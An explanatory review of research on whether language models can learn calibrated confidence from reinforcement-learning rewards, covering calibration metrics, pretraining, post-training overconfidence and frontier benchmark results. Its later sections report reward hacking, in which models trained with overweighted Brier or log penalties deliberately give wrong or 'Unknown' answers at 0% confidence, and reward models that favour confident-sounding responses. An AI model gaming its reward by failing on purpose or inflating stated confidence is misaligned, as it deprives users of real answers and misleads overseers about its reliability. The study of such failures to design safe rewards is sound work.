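# Whether Language Models Can Learn Calibration from Reward Alone

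## What is calibration, and what would it mean to learn it from reward alone?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) introduces the formal definition with the standard example of weather forecasting. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. The same test applies to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a given text. If the model answers questions and attaches a calibrated confidence to each answer, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

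People act on confident answers and double-check hesitant ones, so a model with meaningless confidence figures is hard to use safely even when it is usually right. But developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

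Much of the recent progress in language models comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an answer, receives a score, and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. An obvious idea is to make the score also depend on the model's stated confidence. It is still an open question whether that is enough to make a model calibrated, or whether calibration has to come from somewhere else.

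### Calibration and discrimination on 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It has a 90% chance of getting each of the 100 easy ones right and a 30% chance on each of the 100 hard ones. It gets 90 easy questions and 30 hard ones right, for a total of 120 out of 200, or 60%.

Suppose the model gets 60% of its answers right and writes "60%" next to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. If it instead writes "90%" on the easy half, where 90% of its answers are right, and "30%" on the hard half, where 30% are right, it is still perfectly calibrated, and the reader can now see which answers are more likely to be wrong. Its discrimination has improved, meaning that its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones.

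Researchers use three numbers to keep track of this. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. The model that always writes 60% has one group, and the model that writes 90% and 30% has two. The gap is zero in every group, so both models have the same ECE, zero.

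AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. The example has 120 × 80 = 9,600 such pairs. If the model always writes 60%, every pair is a tie and AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. If it writes 90% and 30%, the bet wins on 6,300 pairs, ties on 3,000 and loses on 300, which gives an AUROC of 0.81.

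The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Always writing 60% gives 0.16 for each of the 120 right answers and 0.36 for each of the 80 wrong ones, for an average of 0.24. Writing 90% and 30% instead lowers the average to 0.15.

An overconfident model might write "100%" on the easy half and "80%" on the hard half. It would sort the questions exactly as well as the 90%/30% model does, but its figures would be far too high.

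| Confidence on easy half / hard half | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% / 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 100% / 80% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The Brier score responds to both properties, and the reason is a decomposition that *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) sets out:

Brier score = variance of the outcomes − sharpness + calibration error

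The variance of the outcomes is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, whatever the model writes. Sharpness, or resolution, is how much the true success rate varies between the confidence groups. It is zero when there is only one group and 0.09 when the groups succeed 90% and 30% of the time, so a calibrated model that separates those two groups scores 0.24 − 0.09 = 0.15. The overconfident model is equally sharp, but its inflated figures add a calibration term of 0.13, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and true success rate. Its score is therefore 0.28, worse than the 0.24 of the model that always writes 60%.

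Something close to the flat forecaster turns up in real data. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested models from Qwen2.5, an openly available family, on facts and mathematics. The models got 28% of 842 questions right. After calibration, their stated confidence had a better ECE than agreement between repeated answers (0.037 against 0.070), because it stayed close to the overall success rate. But agreement had twice the resolution, and so the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence needed the calibration to stay that close to the success rate. When simply asked for a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 responses.

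In the opposite case, a model's confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones but is poorly calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues compared the stated confidence of a model trained to forecast news events with a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. The two were nearly equal at separating correct forecasts from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the classifier. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time.

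ECE has two other weaknesses. It depends on how wide the groups are. On the same questions, the internal classifier in the study by Ghosh and colleagues had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen groups and 0.034 with ten. ECE also favours an uninformative strategy. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that always predicting the base rate, the overall share of correct answers, does at least as well as honest forecasting on ECE and the other established calibration measures. So if a training method lowers ECE without improving any other measure, the model may have learned only its average accuracy.

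### Four places to read a confidence

The example took the confidence figures as given. With a real model, they usually come from one of four sources.

Token probabilities give a measure of a model's confidence without asking the model to state one. A language model writes in small pieces of text, or tokens, and at every step it computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer, usually with an adjustment for length because each extra token shrinks the product. But this measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be correct. A model that has already reasoned its way to "Paris" will write "Paris" with near certainty, whether or not the reasoning was any good. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they averaged the probabilities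 of the tokens in the final answer. The scores were inflated because the model had already committed to an answer before writing it.

To measure agreement between samples, one asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and counts how many answers mean the same thing. This takes several times as much computation as asking once, and ten samples can give only a coarse score. The score also depends on the amount of randomness. When Sarfati and colleagues increased it, the share of answers with the most common meaning fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37%. The raw share is therefore not a probability of being right, and a model can also make the same mistake ten times in a row.

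Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is the most important kind in practice because users see it, but it can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Ghosh and colleagues asked for it in three ways: as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The three barely correlated (the highest rank correlation was 0.25). Under that scoring, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had put their confidence at 90 or more.

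A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, without changing the model itself. From many examples labeled by whether the answer was right, the probe learns which patterns of activation go with right answers. A successful probe shows that the information is available inside the model, but not that the model uses it. Even the evidence that it is available sometimes needs careful interpretation. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answers would disagree. At the depth where the probes first became useful, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did as well or better in 9 of 11 tests on factual recall.

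These four sources are not interchangeable. In the same study, verbalized confidence was almost unrelated to the other signals, with a pooled correlation of 0.09. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) compared several of these signals on three models and found that verbalized confidence did best on one, while probes were generally best on the other two. Anyone who claims that a model "is calibrated" therefore has to name the signal. In work on reinforcement learning, the signal is nearly always verbalized confidence, since the model writes it as part of its output and a reward can score it directly.

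### How a language model learns

Pretraining, the first stage, takes a network with random parameters and trains it to predict the next token in a body of text that now runs to tens of trillions of tokens. At each step the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the model is trained to assign probabilities from the beginning. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) credits this stage with the model's grasp of language, knowledge of the world and ability to reason. The text also includes many examples of people expressing doubt or certainty, with varying justification.

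Supervised fine-tuning applies the same penalty to a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. It can directly teach a model to state its confidence if the examples include statements such as "I am 70% sure." But someone has to supply the figures. A figure that suits one model may be wrong for another that is more or less accurate on the subject, so the figures ought to come from the success rate of the model being trained.

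In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of imitating examples. A scoring function gives each answer a number, and the training step raises or lowers the probability of all the answer's tokens according to that number. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method that Damani and colleagues used, the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average. The score may come from a second model fitted to human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. For questions with known solutions, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this correctness-only reward, a lucky guess gets the same score as a careful derivation, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

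A calibration reward changes the last part. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the correctness score:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81. A wrong answer at 30% loses only 0.09. Over the 200 questions, a model that always writes 60% averages 0.60 − 0.24 = 0.36, and one that writes 90% and 30% averages 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. There is thus something to gain from telling the two halves apart (the penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best expected score goes to the true probability).

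However, the reward depends only on what the model wrote and whether the answer was right, not on the model's activations or how it arrived at its figure. If the easy hundred questions were all about geography and the hard hundred all about chemistry, a model could get the full 0.45 by writing 90% whenever a question mentioned a country. The reward also never contains the success rate itself, because each answer is either right or wrong. And it can only reinforce something the model already does sometimes. If all the answers in a GRPO group state 60%, training cannot reinforce any other figure from that group.

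Reward gives a model little information to learn from. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of parameter-efficient fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that reinforcement learning provides roughly one bit per answer, while supervised learning provides information with every token. By that estimate, a run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each provides about 320,000 bits. Adding a calibration term to the reward adds little information, because the model itself produces the confidence and the only new information in the score is still whether the answer was right.

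A little information can improve a model substantially if the model already has most of what it needs. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers in a model with over seven billion, and the model reached 91% on a set of school mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. Before any of this training, the model had scored at least 76%. Thirteen numbers are unlikely to hold much mathematics, so they more likely bring out ability the model already had. Experiments on mathematics scores cannot settle whether the same is true of confidence.

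### Two readings of "reward alone"

Calibration in a finished model could come from the reward, the data, the architecture, or an explicit measurement of uncertainty that is given to the model. The data could be the pretraining text or examples that include confidence figures. The architecture could contribute through a separate output for confidence. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a small image classifier with one output layer for the decision and another for the probability that the decision is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses explicit measurement, trying to teach a model to state how far its own repeated answers agree. Real training recipes tend to mix these sources. One version of the method by Damani and colleagues begins with a short supervised stage that uses analyses of uncertainty written by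 a different model, so any resulting calibration is due to data as well as reward.

"Learning calibration from reward alone" can then mean two quite different things.

On the strong reading, reward builds the ability from nothing. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* gives a small-scale example. A small network judges whether a stimulus is left or right, and on a random half of the trials it can instead take a "sure" option worth 0.7 times the reward for a correct choice. The best policy is to take the sure option whenever the chance of being right is below 70%. Supervised learning is awkward here because the right move depends on the network's own state during the trial, so nobody can specify the target in advance. Reward doesn't require that target, which is probably the best argument for using it. However, the network learns only a single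 threshold on a simple perceptual task, which is much easier than putting a percentage on an answer about history or chemistry.

Nobody could run the literal equivalent with a language model, because a network with random settings writes gibberish. Every answer scores zero, so no answer is above average and there is nothing to reinforce. A more sensible version of the strong reading starts with a model that already has language and knowledge. The question is then whether reward can create a signal about the model's own correctness where there was none before.

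On the weak reading, learning calibration from reward alone means that reward is the only thing added to a pretrained model. The model keeps everything it learned in pretraining, possibly including some internal trace of whether it knows the answer, and training adds a calibration reward without confidence labels or an extra output. For example, the main experiment by Damani and colleagues starts from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and goes straight to reinforcement learning. Nearly all the experiments with language models are of this kind. When one succeeds, it shows that reward was enough to get calibrated statements out of that particular pretrained model, but not whether reward created the underlying signal or taught the model to report a signal it already had.

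## How well calibrated is a model before it is trained on rewards?

Pretraining already pushes a language model towards calibration, because its penalty for each token (the negative logarithm of the token's probability) is a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of the training texts continue a certain passage with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". The model's average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives "Canberra" a probability of 70% and "Sydney" 30%. If it gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 10%, the average rises to 0.76, because the penalty is much larger when the next word is "Sydney".

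Pretraining also measures the size of the error precisely. The gradient, which determines how training changes each token's raw score, equals the model's probability for that token minus the outcome (1 if the token came next, 0 if it did not) under this penalty. For the model that gives "Canberra" a 90% probability when it comes next 70% of the time, the gradient averages 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, and training lowers the score until the gap closes. Pretraining computes the gradient exactly for every token in the vocabulary, whereas reinforcement learning can only estimate the right direction from a handful of sampled answers.

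However, pretraining teaches a model to match its training text, even when the text is wrong. If 30% of the texts wrongly name Sydney as Australia's capital, a perfectly trained model will name it 30% of the time.

### From tokens to whole answers

When the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, calibration over tokens is calibration over answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested this on pretrained models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. When the model only had to choose a lettered option, the largest models were well calibrated across a wide range of tests, and calibration nearly always improved with size. But calibration depended heavily on the format. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full, and when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.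 Even the largest model picked "none of the above" too rarely.

For open questions, calibrated token predictions don't guarantee calibrated answers. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer in different words, and a model can estimate how often a sentence starts with "It's" without knowing the capital. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of when calibration should still carry over from tokens to answers. They measure confidence by sampling 50 answers and calculating the share that have the most common meaning.

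Suppose that on questions where this share is 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its pretraining loss by making every phrasing of that answer a little less likely:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^τ

τ depends only on the model's confidence, and strings with any other meaning keep their old weight. In this case τ is about −0.44, which lowers the share from 70% to 60% and cuts the average loss by about 0.02 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over whole answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

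The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining does not miss improvements that are easy to learn, and that this improvement is easy whenever the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing. The prediction has to come first because a model writes token by token, so making "Paris" less likely overall requires adjusting the odds of opening tokens such as "It's" and "The". The model only has to predict which answers it tends to give, not which are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove only weaker claims for both assumptions.

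If the argument is right, pretrained models should be calibrated when they answer directly. They may not be calibrated when they reason at length first, because the final answer then depends on reasoning the model has not yet done. There is also no particular reason to expect calibration after training with a different kind of loss, such as one based on rewards.

More than 650 evaluations on mathematics and general-knowledge questions mostly support this. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones, unlike in the multiple-choice tests. When the same models wrote out their reasoning, they became underconfident on mathematics. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but too few of the samples gave that answer.

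Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the mechanism more directly. For five pretrained Qwen2.5 models, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. Where the add-on succeeded, the model was well calibrated. This is encouraging, but there were only 15 combinations of model and answer style, and the poor results came from the five with written-out reasoning and from the smallest model answering in sentences. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between answering directly and reasoning first.

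The theory also doesn't cover verbalized confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues leave out of scope.

### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues came closer to asking a model directly about its confidence. They had the model answer a question, then showed it its own answer and asked whether it was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence.

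Without worked examples in the prompt, the model's probabilities clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, they were reasonably calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, so the model could apparently distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones to some extent before it could assign them sensible probabilities. Larger models were better at judging their own answers. Showing a model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped on short answers, though less on code and long mathematical solutions.

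In a second set of experiments, the model had to be trained to estimate whether it could answer a question correctly before proposing an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output for this probability and sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the whole model on these labels, so its estimates came from direct supervision rather than pretraining alone.

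The 52-billion-parameter model was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. Kadavath and colleagues tested how far this skill transferred to other tasks, including school mathematics, and compared the model with a version trained on trivia, arithmetic, story endings and Python functions. Neither version had been trained on school mathematics.

| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
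|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a story passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The version trained only on trivia separated the sums it could do from the ones it couldn't even better than it did for trivia. Its ranking transferred to arithmetic but its actual percentages did not, and its Brier score was more than four times that of the version that had seen arithmetic. On the story passages, the trivia-trained version gave low probabilities to everything. AUROC on unfamiliar tasks generally rose with model size, so a modern model might do better, but this extrapolates from four models from 2022.

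A model could do well on all of this by learning which questions are hard in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of the same size with different pretraining data and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only model B did. For B, the averages were 48% and 41%. The predictions therefore reflect something specific to each model, but the difference is only about six percentage points. In a follow-up, they trained each model to predict which questions the other got right. Model B learned to predict its own successes better than A did (AUROC 0.872 against 0.846), but the two models predicted A's successes equally well.

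The predictions also changed sensibly with the context. The model put its chance of knowing the answer at 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. That rose to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article came before the question, although the model had never been trained on questions with articles attached. This rules out a fixed lookup of hard and easy topics, but the model could still have been following a crude rule, such as raising the figure whenever a passage shares words with the question.

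### What ordinary post-training does to confidence

Most people only use language models that have gone through post-training, meaning supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known plot of how post-training affects calibration. It compares the probability GPT-4 gave to each option on a set of multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The points lie close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, before post-training but clearly depart from it afterwards. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams in the report, so the model had not simply become worse at answering.

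The damage can be fairly easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues saw the same damage in models they had trained on human preferences. They largely repaired it on three different tests by dividing the raw scores behind the model's probabilities by 2.5 each time. With two options, this turns a 98% into an 83%. Since the division keeps the options in the same order, the information about which one was more likely to be right must have survived. They warn that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that no such correction could undo.

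Rewarding only correctness would inflate these probabilities. Suppose a pretrained model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and these are also their chances of being right. On average, its answers are right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Under a correctness-only reward, it does best by always giving the likelier answer, which raises its accuracy to 70%. But all its samples then agree, so its apparent confidence is 100%, which is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

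That explanation covers token probabilities and agreement, but not verbalized confidence, because a correctness-only reward ignores what confidence a model states. Human preferences do affect verbalized confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) finds that training on human feedback leads models to state higher confidence in their own responses, and traces this to the reward model, which stands in for human judges. Reward models gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, regardless of quality. Two modified training methods, one of which retrains the reward model on responses with explicit confidence scores, reduced the calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that the chat format may play a part, because instruction-tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues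 (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary grading also favours guessing over "I don't know".

Researchers disagree about which stage of training harms calibration most. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributes most of the harm to supervised instruction tuning and finds that later training on human feedback changed little. Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the opposite in three versions of the model Mistral-7B. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were both better calibrated than the one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Differences in training data may explain some of the disagreement. A proper loss only pulls the model towards the data it is trained on, and the 2023 study found that poorly distributed synthetic examples harmed calibration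 more.

For correctness rewards, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways to continue training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model whose developers had already finished its training with GRPO. The three methods, all applied to the same data, are supervised learning, more GRPO, and direct preference optimization. Supervised learning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. More GRPO made the model more accurate, and the higher accuracy alone narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, a model that is always 95% confident has an ECE of 0.25 when it is right 70% of the time and 0.15 when it is right 80% of the time, but its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

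Post-training may harm some kinds of confidence more than others. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), GPT-4's written percentages were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction like the one Kadavath and colleagues used. Developers may also be giving up some calibration when they train a model to produce fewer falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows that a model that predicts text well will produce falsehoods at some minimum rate, even under ideal conditions.

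### Frontier models in 2026

Developers rarely publish calibration results, so most of the evidence on current models comes from outside benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI, the data company that runs its leaderboard, uses each model's stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but gives large gaps more weight. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the results as of 18 February 2026. The last column below adds the first two to give the confidence that would produce the model's error if it stated the same confidence on every question. The model's actual average confidence can't have been much higher than this.

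| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |

These figures are very poor, and there has been less progress than they suggest. The best models have much lower calibration errors than the worst, but they also get many more questions right. The sum of accuracy and calibration error shows no such trend, and Gemini's error is what a model with the same accuracy would get by stating 96% confidence on every question. Mistakes in the answer key also account for some of the error. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry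 and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong, which raises its measured error.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), an easier test, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the matching odds. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, yet on Humanity's Last Exam it has an error of 46 with only a third of its answers right, which is hard to reach without a lot of overconfidence. Calibration therefore depends on the questions as well as the model, so a single figure for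 Claude's calibration would not mean much.

Some evidence also comes from unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave each one a probability of success and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, even though the model had already left out the conjectures it thought it was unlikely to settle. The margin of error is wide, however, because there were only 87 attempts, all by one model.

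### Why the strong reading is hard to test

A reward experiment that starts from one of these models can build on calibration the model already has. Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, one of the five models on which Nakkiran and colleagues tested their mechanism. When that model answers school mathematics problems directly, agreement between its samples already gives a good estimate of how often it is right. The model therefore already distinguishes questions that are harder for it from easier ones, but it must still learn from the reward to write the corresponding number after reasoning, where the pretrained models were less well calibrated.

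*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's activations contain well-calibrated information about its accuracy, and that this information is almost independent of the confidence the model states. If so, reward could improve stated confidence a lot without creating any new information.

A clean test of the strong reading would need a model with no usable information about its own accuracy, but pretraining seems to provide that information along with language and knowledge. It would be more practical to find a type of question on which neither agreement between samples nor a probe predicts whether the model answers correctly, and then test whether a calibration reward can produce discrimination there.

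## Does a proper scoring rule guarantee calibration?

A proper scoring rule guarantees that a model earns the most, on average, when it states the true probability that its answer is right. It doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model. The first claim takes only a few lines of algebra. Damani and colleagues used the reward

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where q is the stated confidence and "correct" is again 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The model then earns 1 − (1 − q)² with probability p and −q² with probability 1 − p, so on average it earns

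expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the model states 70%, 0.45 if it states 90% and 0.40 if it states 100%.

Squaring the distance between q and the outcome is essential. If the reward subtracted the plain distance, the average reward would be q × (2p − 1), and the model would do best by stating 100% whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong and 0% whenever it was more likely wrong.

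When the model's stated confidence q equals the probability p that its answer is correct, its expected reward is p². This grows with p, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If one candidate answer has a 70% chance of being correct and another has 20%, the first has an expected reward of 0.49 and the second 0.04. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the most probable answer and states its true probability. In principle, then, the calibration term does not reduce accuracy.

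### When a wrong answer pays

The second half of the theorem depends on the balance between the two terms. Without the correctness term, a model that honestly reports its probability p of being right scores −p(1 − p) on average. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores −0.21, and only an answer that is certain to be right or certain to be wrong reaches the maximum of zero. A model can rarely be certain of being right, but it can get the maximum score on every question by leaving the answer empty, which guarantees that it is wrong, and reporting 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it converged on this strategy.

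Keeping the correctness term doesn't help if the Brier term is too heavy. With a weight of k on the Brier penalty, an honest model earns

expected reward = p − k × p(1 − p) = kp² − (k − 1)p

With k = 2, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. If the model's best answer to a hard question has a 40% chance of being right, honest attempts earn −0.08 on average, while a nonsense answer with 0% confidence earns 0. If one response in a GRPO group is "unknown" with 0% confidence, it will tend to score above the honest attempts, and training will reinforce it. With k = 3, failing on purpose earns more than an honest attempt on every question where the model's chance of being right is below two thirds, but with k = 1 or less it never earns more.

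The logarithmic score, which pretraining also uses, is riskier. For a stated confidence q, it adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. When this is combined with a correctness reward of 1, a deliberate wrong answer with 0% confidence earns more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Giving the score a smaller weight lowers that threshold but can't remove it, because ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero. In a small guessing game that Damani and colleagues built to test this, the log reward produced a model that gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time, leaving it almost perfectly calibrated but never right.

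Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards rule it out. They let a right answer earn f(q) and a wrong one g(q), where both can be almost any smooth function of the stated confidence. A reward scheme is safe if it meets three conditions:

- q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0 for every q between 0 and 1, where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two payments change.
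- f never falls and g never rises as q increases.
- As q approaches zero, f is at least as large as g.

Under the first condition, a model whose chance of being right equals its stated confidence gains nothing by changing that confidence slightly. The second condition ensures that this stated confidence maximizes the expected reward, and it is the only one that does if f and g change strictly with q. A reward for correctness alone satisfies only the weaker, non-strict version, because every stated confidence earns the same reward.

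The third condition prevents a model from gaining reward by failing deliberately. If the model reports its confidence q honestly, a small increase in its chance of being right changes its expected reward at a rate of f(q) − g(q), so this difference must not be negative. Because f rises and g falls with confidence, the difference is smallest at zero, and checking it there is enough. The doubled Brier penalty fails because a right answer at 0% confidence earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a wrong one earns 0. Doubling the correctness reward as well would fix this.

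### What happened when models could game the reward

Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with rewards that meet these conditions and rewards that don't. They used two mathematics collections (BigMath and DeepMath-103K) and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. They also made a harder version of HotpotQA by removing two passages at random, so some questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training.

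| Reward | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness and log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
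| Correctness and log at 0.19 weight | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 31.4 |

A pure log reward gave near-zero accuracy, as the pure Brier reward did. With the doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about 16% of its right answers on easy questions in the modified HotpotQA, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if it mainly stopped trying to answer questions it was likely to get wrong. In some responses it wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This could be hard to notice in practice, because overall accuracy can still rise during training while the model stops trying to answer some of the questions.

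The algebra did not predict where the hacking would occur. On hard BigMath questions, the model was right less than a third of the time, so failing would have increased its reward under the doubled penalty, but accuracy barely changed. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to zero at every level of difficulty, including the easy questions where correctness-only training reached 53%. This may be because the model couldn't tell easier DeepMath questions from harder ones. The relevant p would then be its accuracy over the whole set, which was probably below one half. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

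The last row of the table shows a fix that works for the log score. At a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a wrong answer earns more reward than a correct one only when the model's confidence is below 1 in 203. The lowest confidence the model could register in these experiments was 1 in 202, so it never had a reason to fail on purpose.

### From exam penalties to a scoring rule

Asking when a model should decline to answer leads to the same rewards. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) starts from how most benchmarks grade, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance p of being right earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0, so a model should always guess to maximize its score.

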